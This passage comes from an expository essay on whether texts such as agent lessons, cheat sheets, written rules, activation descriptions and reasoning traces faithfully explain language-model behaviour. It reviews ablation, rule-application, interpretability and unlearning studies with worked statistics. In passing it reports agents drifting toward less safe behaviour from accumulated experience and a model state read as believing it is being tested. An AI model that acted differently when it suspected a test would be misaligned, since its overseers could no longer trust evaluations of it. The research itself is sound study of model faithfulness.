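Roth and colleagues think that averaging is the main cause. Each sentence gives a slightly different estimate of how well the picture fits the category, and the average is more reliable than any one of them. When they used only the best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy fell. If CLIP had been detecting round shapes, using only that description should have helped.

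An agent receives one prompt and doesn't average over many, so this mechanism can't explain the ReasoningBank result. But it shows that meaningful text can improve a model for a reason that has little to do with what the text means, and nobody could have found this out by reading the text.

Roth and colleagues also found text whose meaning did help. Adding a broad category, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle", raised plain CLIP's average to 58.96%. On satellite images, adding "land use" raised the score from 40.78% to 48.86%. The broader term clarifies ambiguous category names such as "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete. GPT-3's descriptions also helped a little when the researchers combined them with broad categories and random text.

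### When a lesson leads the agent astray

Zhao and colleagues offer three reasons why agents make so little use of their lessons. One is that the lessons are often too vague or don't fit the task. As evidence, they examined WebArena tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted these failures into three types. In some, the lessons distracted the agent from the task. In others, it relied on assumptions about a website that were wrong. In the rest, it jumped to a conclusion without checking. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the percentages fit the following numbers of cases:

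| Site | Cases | Distraction | Wrong assumptions | Premature conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 31 | 45.2% | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Management system | 22 | 40.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Forum | 15 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Map | 16 | 18.8% | 31.3% | 50.0% |

The two smaller Qwen3 models were mostly distracted, in 61% to 87% of cases depending on the model and the site.

These failures are odd evidence that agents neglect the lessons, because in many of them the agent relied on the lessons too much. In one example, the user wanted to know the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent had a quite specific lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. It cited this lesson, followed it by not opening the order, and reported the visible total of $2,126.32.

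The same example raises a doubt about the scoring. Without lessons, the agent reported a refund of $365.42 for a different order, and the evaluation marked this as a success. Another example in the paper dates that order to May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge outcomes in this set-up, and it seems to have accepted a wrong answer.

The case numbers add up to 84 tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them. Since the lessons raised success on every site, at least 88 tasks must have changed in the other direction. So the outcome changed on at least 172 of the 584 tasks, or about 29%. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the agent's choices were partly random, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often two identical runs would differ. But as with the codebook whose entries He and colleagues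 reversed, gains and losses can largely cancel out in the overall score.

Real lessons may help the agent succeed at some tasks and make it fail at about as many others, while symbols do neither. The success rates could then be nearly equal even if the agent paid close attention to the lessons. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but they mostly measure success. A better test would compare the agent's actions on each task with real lessons and with symbols, and check whether they differ more often than between two runs with the same lessons.

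Success rates on ordinary tasks can also miss changes in safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, reports that experience gathered only from harmless tasks can make agents behave less safely in high-risk situations. The paper attributes this to the experience's focus on getting tasks done.

The study shows that the advice in the lessons has little net effect on how often agents succeed. That is enough to rule out the usual explanation of why an agent with lessons does better on average, but it doesn't establish that agents ignore their lessons. Nor does it show that advice in lessons must have little effect, because, as *Ingest* points out, the study didn't test any method of writing lessons specifically so that an agent can act on them.

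### What the gradients measured

The second proposed reason is that models process prompts in a way that favours the current task over stored lessons. To test this, Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output, using a method called integrated gradients.

A gradient measures how much an output would change if one input changed very slightly. This can be misleading. Suppose an output rises in step with an input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, and the input is now 2. A slight change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, but without the input there would be no output. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline b, such as zero, and averaging the gradient along the way to the actual input x:

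influence of input i = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient between b and x

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which correctly attributes the whole output to the input.

Zhao and colleagues' formula multiplies each attention weight, which controls how much the model draws on one token when processing another, by the size of its gradient. Unlike integrated gradients, it uses no baseline and does not average along a path. To save memory, they used only the size of each token's gradient, averaged over the relevant part of the prompt. They cite earlier work in which this simpler measure correlated strongly with the attention-based one. The simpler measure is still much closer to an ordinary gradient than to integrated gradients, so it can give a low score to a text that matters a lot.

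In ExpeL, run with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the lessons scored low on the measure in every layer, meaning at every stage of the model's processing. The records scored moderately, and the steps the agent had taken so far on the current task had the highest score in the later layers. This is what we would expect if the lessons had little influence.

However, the researchers took the measurement just before the agent's last action. By then, an agent looking for a mug may be standing in front of it, and what it has just seen should matter more than general advice. Lessons about how to search would have their effect at the beginning. Averaging over tokens could also hide the influence of a lesson in which only a few words matter.

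One result shows that the score doesn't track meaning. When the researchers removed the lessons and left only their heading, the score for that part of the prompt rose in the early layers. They interpret this as the model briefly treating the empty section as potentially informative.

The gradients are therefore weak evidence for a built-in bias against lessons. They are consistent with the behavioural results and don't depend on success rates, but they come from one family of models and one agent system.

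### Questions the agent could answer anyway

The third proposed reason is that the model already knows enough from training to do some tasks without stored experience. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ExpeL on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly.

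| Change | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Records empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Records shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Records irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

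No change lowered a score by more than five points, and the largest difference was an increase of seven. Here, damaging the records no longer mattered more than damaging the lessons.

The samples are small. With 100 questions and a score of 48, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 100), or about five points. Using the same questions each time removes part of this uncertainty, but the scores are still too imprecise to separate lessons that do nothing from lessons that add three or four points. All seven changes raised the larger model's score on 2Wiki, but this adds little evidence because each comparison uses the same original run. If that run scored slightly low by chance, all seven would look like improvements.

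The same limit applies to ReasoningBank. The forum had 106 tasks, so a benefit of eight points would be about nine tasks. If the symbols preserved only half of it, the difference would be four or five tasks, which is easy to miss. We therefore can't tell from the data whether symbols keep all of the benefit or only a good part of it. This objection doesn't apply to the large losses from damaged records in ALFWorld.

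Zhao and colleagues conclude from these results that models rely on internal knowledge, but the agent could also search Wikipedia and may have found the facts there. With scores of 37 to 62, it still got many questions wrong, so its knowledge and searches together were often not enough. The table does support the conclusion that the agent didn't need these particular notes. To show that the answers came from the weights, the researchers would have had to remove the search tool as well.

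### Neglected or merely unnecessary

Prior knowledge may still explain why many lessons made no difference. One lesson is to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a competent model would probably do anyway. If so, it is like the injury rule in the customer email example, and deleting or scrambling it can't show whether the agent ignored the lesson or the lesson merely added nothing new.

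A reader could still use a redundant lesson to predict the agent's actions, but a neglected one might describe something the agent never does.

As with the codebooks, it takes a text that conflicts with what the model would do by itself to show whether an agent ignores its lessons or just finds them unnecessary. The study's appendix mentions reversing the logic of a lesson as a form of corruption, but the printed example only has words missing. A real reversal would advise the agent to accept the first search result without checking the name. An agent that had merely found the original lesson unnecessary might then start making mistakes, while one that ignored its lessons would keep checking. Lessons containing invented facts would also work, since the model can't already know them. The refund case suggests that agents sometimes follow a lesson when they would otherwise have acted differently,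 but one case can't show how often.

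## Giving the same text to a different reader

The tests on agents kept the model the same and changed its notes. One can also keep a text the same and change who or what applies it. If a text S and an input x leave only one possible answer, then any two competent readers M₁ and M₂ should reach it:

M₁(S, x) = M₂(S, x)

When two readers of the same text give different answers, either the text left the answer open or one of them applied it wrongly. Agreement is weaker evidence about the text, because the readers may share background knowledge. Two models given the instruction "Name the capital of the country" will agree on nearly every country, although the instruction contains no capitals.

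### GPT-4.1's cheat sheets with Gemini

Honda and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the cheat sheets that GPT-4.1 had written. On most of the eight tasks, Gemini improved about as much as GPT-4.1 had. On the others, it did worse with the cheat sheet than with a few demonstrations, but still better than with the full set.

Honda and colleagues set the grey tasks aside because the full set of demonstrations didn't help Gemini on them either. That is fair for testing whether a sheet can replace demonstrations, but these tasks matter more for judging what a sheet explains. With GPT-4.1, the sheet failed to beat eight demonstrations only on Disambiguation QA. With Gemini, it failed on more than one task, so at least one sheet must have helped GPT-4.1 but not Gemini, and nobody could have predicted both results from that sheet alone.

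The successful transfers show that GPT-4.1 isn't the only model that can use the sheets, even though it was told to leave out whatever it found easy. But Gemini may find the same things easy. Tests that Honda and colleagues dropped provide some evidence for this. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 86.3 on a set of mathematics problems with 8 demonstrations and 82.3 with 400. On science questions it scored 57.1 with 8 and 56.7 with 250. GPT-4.1 didn't benefit from extra demonstrations on these tests either, and the researchers suggest that both models already had the knowledge from training. A sheet that omitted such knowledge would work for either model, but not for a person who lacked it.

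The two models can also show similar gains while giving different answers. Counting how often they agree on individual questions, with and without the sheet, would be more informative. If they agreed on 88 of 100 questions with it and 80 without it, the sheet could hardly be the main reason they agreed.

### When a program applies the rules

An ordinary computer program is a stricter reader than a second language model because it has no general knowledge to fill gaps with. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used programs to separate writing a rule from applying it. Its main model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful.

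GPT-4 received a few examples and proposed five rules. A program applied each rule to those examples and kept the one that got the most right. GPT-4 then received the examples on which that rule had failed and proposed five new rules, for up to three rounds. The program then applied the best rule to new examples without access to the original ones, so the rule had to contain everything the program needed.

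There were four sets of tasks:

- ACRE: which objects turn on a light
- MiniSCAN: how to translate invented words into sequences of colours
- List Functions: how one list of numbers becomes another
- MiniARC: how one 5 × 5 grid of coloured cells becomes another

In a MiniSCAN task, the rules might be "siun → BLUE" and "A mcneilt → A A A", where "mcneilt" means "repeat three times". The translation of "siun mcneilt" would then be BLUE BLUE BLUE.

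Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply the rules it had written. The first figure in the table is the percentage of new examples answered correctly, and the second is the percentage of tasks with every new example correct.

| Tasks | GPT-4 answers directly, with no written rule | A program applies GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 applies its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 / 28.0 | 82.5 / 59.0 | 77.8 / 47.0 |
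| MiniSCAN | 61.7 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 / 39.6 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 65.8 / 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 / 13.8 | 18.7 / 14.6 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

The program did better than GPT-4 with the same rules on all four sets. On MiniSCAN, the drop from 93.3% to 67.6% of examples correct is a better measure of the gap than the fall from 85% to zero in tasks solved, because solving a task means getting all ten of its new examples right. A reader that gets 67.6% of examples right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would solve only 0.676¹⁰, or about 2%, of tasks. The gap in examples correct is still large, and neither step-by-step reasoning (65.5%) nor a majority vote over five attempts (67.5%) closed it. Two other models of the time did even worse at applying their own MiniSCAN rules. GPT-3.5 fell from 29.3% to 3.0% and Claude 2 from 41.2% to 4.0%.

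In most cases, GPT-4 seems more likely to have lost track of nested rules than to have fallen back on prior knowledge, since invented words give it little to fall back on. But the effect on a human reader is similar, because someone who applied the rules correctly would often have predicted a different answer from GPT-4's.

In List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 wrote its rules in English, and a language model translated them into Python before a program ran them. The translating model could therefore have filled gaps in the rules. Qiu and colleagues inspected some of the translations and found that they were often faithful. Accuracy was also similar when they had GPT-4 write its rules directly in Python (72.5% on lists and 18.1% on grids).

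People and GPT-4 wrote quite different rules for the grids. For one puzzle, a person wrote that the yellow shape slides down and that any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris. GPT-4's rule for the same puzzle was a list of conditions on individual cells and their neighbours. Because the human rule leaves so much to the reader, it is clearer to anyone who knows Tetris, but a program couldn't run it as it stands. With hints about movement, shapes and games, GPT-4 wrote some rules that were easier to read, but its accuracy didn't improve (17.8% with hints, 18.7% without).

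### Right answers without the right rule

On MiniARC, GPT-4 got more examples right by answering directly than the program did by applying GPT-4's rules. GPT-4 could evidently solve some grids without being able to write a rule that solved them. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined this gap with rules they had generated themselves, so they knew the correct rule in every case.

In one of their examples, the first two numbers of a list both become the sum of the second and third, so [3, 3, 7] turns into [10, 10, 7]. A model saw five examples of such a rule. In one test it had to state the rule, and in another it had to transform a new list, such as [3, 4, 7]. These are the results for lists of three numbers:

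| Model | Stated the correct rule | Transformed the new list correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 30% |

Claude 3.5 must have answered correctly without being able to state the rule in at least 35% of cases, even if it answered correctly every time it could state the rule. GPT-4 did not show this gap with lists of eight numbers, where it stated the rule 46% of the time and gave the right answer 42% of the time.

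Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o was guessing the answers, which may be easier to guess than rules. They used three examples and changed one so that it broke the rule. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on answers, so the answers depended heavily on the examples and weren't lucky guesses. But a wrong rule can still give the right answer for a particular list, so the test shows only that the rule the model stated was often a poor account of how it answered, not that it used no rule.

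The researchers also compared direct answers with answers that had to go through a written rule. On 200 list questions, GPT-4o got 76% right when it answered directly and 56% when it first had to write a rule and then apply it, although it stated the correct rule 46% of the time in both conditions. The written rule presumably had more influence on the answers in the second condition. GPT-4o avoided the loss of accuracy when it proposed five rules at a time, checked them against the examples and revised them. It then stated 66% of the rules correctly and got 79% of the answers right.

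Li and colleagues think that models often answer by finding a similar example. They measured the distance between an example x and the new list t by the largest difference in any position:

d(x, t) = max |xₖ − tₖ|

The distance between [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] is 1. On lists of five numbers, GPT-4o answered 66% of questions correctly with randomly chosen examples, 84% when every example was within a distance of 1, and 49% when every number in every example was more than 1 away from its counterpart. Nearby examples help, but GPT-4o must also have another method, since it answered about half the questions correctly without them.

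This suggests another possible reason GPT-4.1 did worse on Disambiguation QA with its own cheat sheet than with all the demonstrations. With the demonstrations, the model could compare a new sentence with similar ones. The cheat sheet leaves out nearly all of those examples, and if the model had relied on similarity, it might not have had a good rule to write down.

The models in *MIRAGE* are much less capable than those of late 2026, so its percentages may not apply to current models. In Zheng and colleagues' more recent text adventures, the best model also trailed people by more when stating the hidden rule than when acting on it, although that experiment was quite different.

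### Letting a program give the answers

If a model writes good rules but applies them unreliably, a developer can have a program apply them instead. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system that does this for sorting texts and for finding names, dates and similar items in them. In the paper's experiments, the rules are regular expressions, patterns that a program can search for. One of them finds court case numbers by looking for "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits.

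The language model Kimi-K2 writes the first rules from a description of the task and some labelled examples. A program runs them, groups their mistakes by type and sends a sample back to the model, which writes corrections. The system hides a separate set of examples from the model and keeps a correction only if it makes the rules more precise on that set or doesn't lower their overall score.

When two rules conflict, the one with higher priority wins. If their priorities are equal, the one with higher accuracy on the held-out set wins, after a discount for small samples. With the usual 95% setting, a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 scores about 34% after the discount, and one that was right 95 times out of 100 scores about 89%.

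If no rule matches an input, the developer can have the system give no answer or query a language model. The request to the model contains the task description, the input and the required format, but none of the rules. Every answer therefore comes from either an identifiable rule or the model, and because the program chooses between them, the developer can label each answer with its source.

Kovács and colleagues tested the system on 200 customer questions to a bank, from 25 categories. Of these, 125 matched at least one of the system's 126 rules, and the rules gave the right category for 122. The same language model, without rules, got 196 of the 200 right. Using rules alone lowers accuracy from 98% to 61%, and nearly all of the drop comes from questions that no rule matched.

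The researchers don't report a score for the rules and the model together, but their figures allow an estimate. If the model made the same four mistakes as before, zero to four of them would fall among the 75 unmatched questions, and the combined system would get 193 to 197 questions right (96.5% to 98.5%). Written rules would fully account for 62.5% of its answers, and the other 37.5% would depend on the model. With an ordinary prompt, it is hard to divide the answers this way even approximately.

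Because each answer can be traced to a rule, a person can also find and repair the faulty one. In a set of court decisions, the rule for quantities wrongly matched case numbers such as 1432/03. After someone told the system in one sentence never to do this, the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. The program shows which rule produced each match, so this diagnosis is clearer than the one Honda and colleagues could make when they edited their cheat sheet. But the score for demographic details fell from 40.4 to 37.7, even though nobody had given feedback on those rules.

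On the court decisions, rules of this kind did better than the language model that wrote them for items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, but worse for people, organisations and places. Rules written in a single pass scored 74.2 on the first group and 7.4 on the second. Repeated correction with the held-out check raised these scores to 83.5 and 44.4. The scores come from single runs and can vary by about three points even for the regular items.

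Kimi-K2 still relies on prior knowledge when it writes the rules. One rule, for example, lists institutions such as the BBC and the House of Lords. But once the knowledge is in a rule, people can see it and test it, and this rule was right only 47% of the time. The same approach wouldn't work for the pronouns in Disambiguation QA, since no pattern of characters can establish whether both readings of a sentence make sense.

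### Descriptions that identify without explaining

A program is useful as a reader because it has so little prior knowledge. A reader made from a copy of the model that the text describes is at the other extreme. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that relies on such a reader. While a model processes text, its internal state at each stage is a long list of numbers called an activation. One adapted copy of the model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone.

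If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) put the scores for three Claude models at about 0.6 to 0.8. So the descriptions carry a good deal of information, at least for this reader.

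Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can do this without being a correct explanation. Suppose it claims that the state appears around apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state. The second could then be false without lowering the score, because the score depends only on how close the rebuilt numbers are to the originals.

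This is a conceptual argument, but some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results support it. In their test, deleting true claims about the input text from the descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim, so a false claim seems to be more useful to the reader when it is close to the truth. The trends were noisy, and the test didn't include claims about what the model was doing with the text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as training goes on, but continue to contain invented details at about the same rate.

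Claims about the model's processing are also hard to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but the paper doesn't call it false, because it can't rule out that the model's computation involved dogs.

Changing a description and observing the effect on the model gives better evidence. In one experiment, a description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from each version and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the description had identified something that affects the choice of rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that such a test can leave unclear what the state represents. For example,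 when a model is described as believing that it is being tested, the state may only register that the prompt looks artificial.

A cheat sheet goes through a similar round trip when the model that wrote it also uses it. A good score shows that the sheet works for that model, but individual lines may still be wrong or unused. Šekrst and Geld suggest testing a doubtful claim by editing it and rebuilding the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, researchers can add the difference to the model's state and see whether the output changes as they would expect if the claim were true. A cheat sheet is already part of the model's input, so they can test a line by editing it and running the model again, without reconstructing an activation.

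## Comparing tasks a model already knows with tasks it does not

When someone edits a line of a cheat sheet and the answers stay the same, the model may already have known what the line contained. Noticing this fallback depends largely on whether the model's prior knowledge is right. Suppose a cheat sheet for a driving test leaves out the meaning of a red light and a new rule about tram lanes in one city. The model will still get the questions about red lights right, so only the questions about tram lanes will show that something is missing.

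Researchers can therefore learn when fallback happens by comparing tasks that a model already knows with tasks that it doesn't.

### Tests on which more examples didn't help

As mentioned earlier, extra demonstrations brought no clear gain on the mathematics and science tests that Honda and colleagues dropped, perhaps because the models already had the knowledge from training. The mathematics tests were MATH500 and GSM8K, and the science test was GPQA, which covers biology, physics and chemistry. These are Gemini 1.5 Pro's full results, including those with cheat sheets:

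| Test | 8 demonstrations | 400 demonstrations (GPQA: 250) | Cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 88.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| GPQA | 57.1 | 56.7 | 60.4 |

Honda and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often solved types of mathematics problem that the few solved examples didn't cover. It also made more formatting errors with the full set of demonstrations, perhaps because the long input distracted it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean its mathematics was worse.

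Prior knowledge is a good explanation for the flat scores on GSM8K, where a score of 94.5 leaves little to learn. It fits GPQA less well, because Gemini got more than 40% of those questions wrong with both 8 and 250 demonstrations. The demonstrations may not have contained the facts that the test questions required, since a solved problem about a molecule is little help with one about a planet. The GSM8K demonstrations came from a different test, MATH500. Scores can stay flat because a model already knows the material, or because the examples contain nothing that helps with the test questions.

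On MATH500, the model scored 88.0 with a cheat sheet of mathematical advice and 86.3 with eight examples and no advice. Someone who saw only the cheat sheet and the 88.0 might credit the advice, so it is easy to miss when a model successfully falls back on prior knowledge.

### Material the model hasn't seen

Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University (2026) designed the opposite kind of test, CL-bench. It has 1,899 tasks that depend on 500 contexts, such as manuals, rulebooks and sets of experimental data. Experts invented some of the material, including the legal system of a fictional country, and altered other material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions. The rest was so obscure or recent that models had probably seen little of it in training.

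The input for a task averages about 10,400 tokens, five times the length of the prompts with Honda and colleagues' cheat sheets. It contains all the new knowledge that the task requires. Experts also wrote about 17 yes-or-no criteria per task, and GPT-5.1 marked the answers against them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a task counts as solved only if the response meets every criterion.

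GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the best result among ten models, which averaged 17.2%. Dou and colleagues report no results for people, so it is unclear how many of the tasks a careful human reader would solve.

They then removed the contexts from a random sample of 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them. So it could solve almost none of the tasks from prior knowledge alone. But that doesn't mean the contexts account for nearly everything in the successful answers. Suppose every task had 17 criteria and a model met each one independently with probability p. It would then solve a share p¹⁷ of the tasks:

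- 23.7% solved corresponds to p = 0.92
- 0.9% solved corresponds to p = 0.76

A model could therefore meet three quarters of the criteria without the context and still solve almost no tasks. Real criteria aren't independent and their number varies, so the true share of criteria met may be much lower. Still, the 0.9% is consistent with prior knowledge contributing a good deal, for instance to how the model sets out a legal judgment. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge in the tasks as new but the reasoning as something the model brings.

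### Ignoring a text is not the same as fallback

Dou and colleagues also recorded what went wrong in the failed answers. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the context, 60% to 66% involved misusing it, and 33% to 46% involved a format error. These categories overlap. At least 16.8% of GPT-5.1's failures involved both ignoring and misusing the context, since its figures for the two add up to 116.8%.

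A model can ignore a text without putting prior knowledge in its place, so the first figure isn't necessarily a rate of fallback. In one task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous goods urgently and told the model to call a function that would bypass the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the documentation didn't include that function. But its alternative plan left out a documented request for airspace clearance, and never filled in the drone's number or the destination. The model more likely lost track of the details, since it is hard to see what it could have learned in training that would make it leave out the destination.

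The effect of context length also suggests that something besides fallback lowers performance. Most models solved about 25–35% of tasks when the context had fewer than 4,000 tokens, and 5–10% when it had more than 32,000. The material was unfamiliar in both cases, so a lack of prior knowledge doesn't explain the drop, although the longer contexts may have had harder tasks.

To identify fallback, researchers would have to look at which wrong answer the model gives. If it applies a real rule of contract law where the fictional country has a different one, and gives the same answer without the context, fallback is a good explanation. The altered contexts would be the best test because they contradict specific facts the model may have learned.

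The February scores are out of date, but later figures are incomplete. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page listed only one model, MiniMax M3, with a self-reported score of 20.5%, so this isn't a meaningful record. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* reports "solid gains" in learning from context for the company's newer model.

Dou and colleagues finished their data after the release of the Tencent models they tested, so the tasks could not have leaked into those models' training. Later models from any company may have been trained on the tasks, because the benchmark is now public. Researchers would need to repeat the test without the contexts before treating the material as new to a later model.

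### Two kinds of faithfulness

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Like a cheat sheet, this reasoning trace is a readable text between the question and the answer, and people often take it as an explanation. But the model writes a new trace for each question, so researchers can compare traces for questions whose answers it could probably recall with traces for questions it had to work out.

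*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. A trace has contextual faithfulness if the answer depends on the trace's text. It has parametric faithfulness if it describes the knowledge that the model draws from its weights to reach the answer.

Suppose a model is asked whether a magnet will pick up a nail or a pencil. It writes "Nails contain iron. Magnets attract iron." and chooses the nail. If someone deletes the first sentence, the model will still choose the nail, because it already knows that nails contain iron. The deletion makes the sentence look irrelevant, even though the fact it states may be why the model chose the nail.

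Editing can also lead readers to trust a trace too much. If someone changes the trace to "Pencils contain iron", the model may follow the mistake and choose the pencil. This shows that a trace can influence the model, but not that the original trace described how the model would have answered without the edit.

### Erasing a step from the weights

Tutek and colleagues get around this by making the model forget the fact. The model first writes a trace for a multiple-choice question, and a program splits the trace into sentences. For each sentence separately, they briefly train the model further so that it is less likely to produce that sentence's content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers. This training changes only a part of the network that earlier research identified as a store of facts. The modified model then answers the question without writing a trace.

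If y is the original answer and y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the answer after the model has unlearned sentence i, the test counts the trace as faithful when

y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ y for at least one i

The experiments used four open models with at most 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a trace. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o mini insert a mistake into a step of the trace, and checked whether the answer changed. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of traces that passed the unlearning test, and the second is the percentage for inserted mistakes:

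| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including all eight on the science question sets ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA. A researcher who only edited the text would therefore probably underestimate how often these traces describe knowledge the model uses.

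Unlearning could also change answers by damaging the model's general abilities. To check this, Tutek and colleagues gave the modified models 20 other questions from the same set. On average, 95% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by no more than 0.3 points.

That is reassuring, but a typical trace has about five sentences, so the answer has about five chances to change. For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning a sentence changed 1.7% of its answers to other questions. If the changes were random and independent, five attempts would change about 8% of answers (1 − 0.983⁵). The measured 39.6% is far higher, so most of that effect seems real. For Mistral on the sports questions, the same calculation gives 23%, about half of the measured 45.3%. The 23% may be too high, because some of the other sports questions needed the fact that the model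 had unlearned.

A low figure doesn't show that the traces are unfaithful, because the model may not have fully unlearned the fact or may have had another way to reach the same answer. Weak unlearning could explain Phi-3's 22.2% on StrategyQA, since the training reduced the probability of the target sentences by only 18.7%, the smallest reduction in the study. Tutek and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound, though random changes could make some of them too high.

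They also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much the probability of that answer fell when the step was unlearned, so people reading a trace were poor at picking out the steps that affected the answer.

A similar experiment could test fallback more directly. Researchers would make the model unlearn an unstated assumption rather than a fact in the trace, for example that people usually meet a director at the director's office. If the model's answer then changed to "ambiguous", the assumption had probably influenced its original answer. The experiment requires access to the weights, so outside researchers couldn't run it on GPT-4.1.

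### Reasoning in languages the model knows less well

Models generally know less in languages with less training text. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that a model relies more on its trace when it can't simply recall the answer. If they are right, damaging the trace should affect the model's answers more in these languages. This difference between languages should also be greater for factual questions than for mathematics, which a model has to work out in any language.

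They tested this with the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They used a large collection of web text to estimate training data. English was the most common of the eight languages in that collection and Yoruba, a West African language, was the least common, with about 66 million times as much English as Yoruba. The questions covered eight subjects, four that mainly tested knowledge, such as world religions and clinical medicine, and four that tested reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters wrote traces and answered the questions.

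The researchers then damaged each trace and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer a fell:

Δ log p = log P(a | x; c) − log P(a | x; c′)

Here x is the question, c the original trace and c′ the damaged one. This measures contextual faithfulness. To see how the fall depends on the amount of text, they fitted the equation

average fall = α_m + γ_s + β × RL + error

where α_m and γ_s allow for differences between models and between subjects. RL is the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens in the language, so β is the change in the fall for every tenfold increase in text. A negative slope means that the trace matters more in languages with less text.

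| Damage to the trace | β, knowledge | β, reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Reword the first three quarters | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

The difference was negative for all four kinds of damage, as predicted, and statistically significant for three. To test significance, Resck and colleagues assigned the eight amounts of text to the languages in all 40,320 possible ways and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the observed one. This method is sensible because there are many answers but only eight languages.

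On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake noticeably lowered the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. When it had an effect, the size didn't differ significantly with the amount of text in the language. So in languages with less text, the models seem to depend on their traces more often, but not more strongly each time.

Comparing identical questions shows a similar pattern. Among knowledge questions with valid answers in both English and Yoruba, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

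### Is confidence the link?

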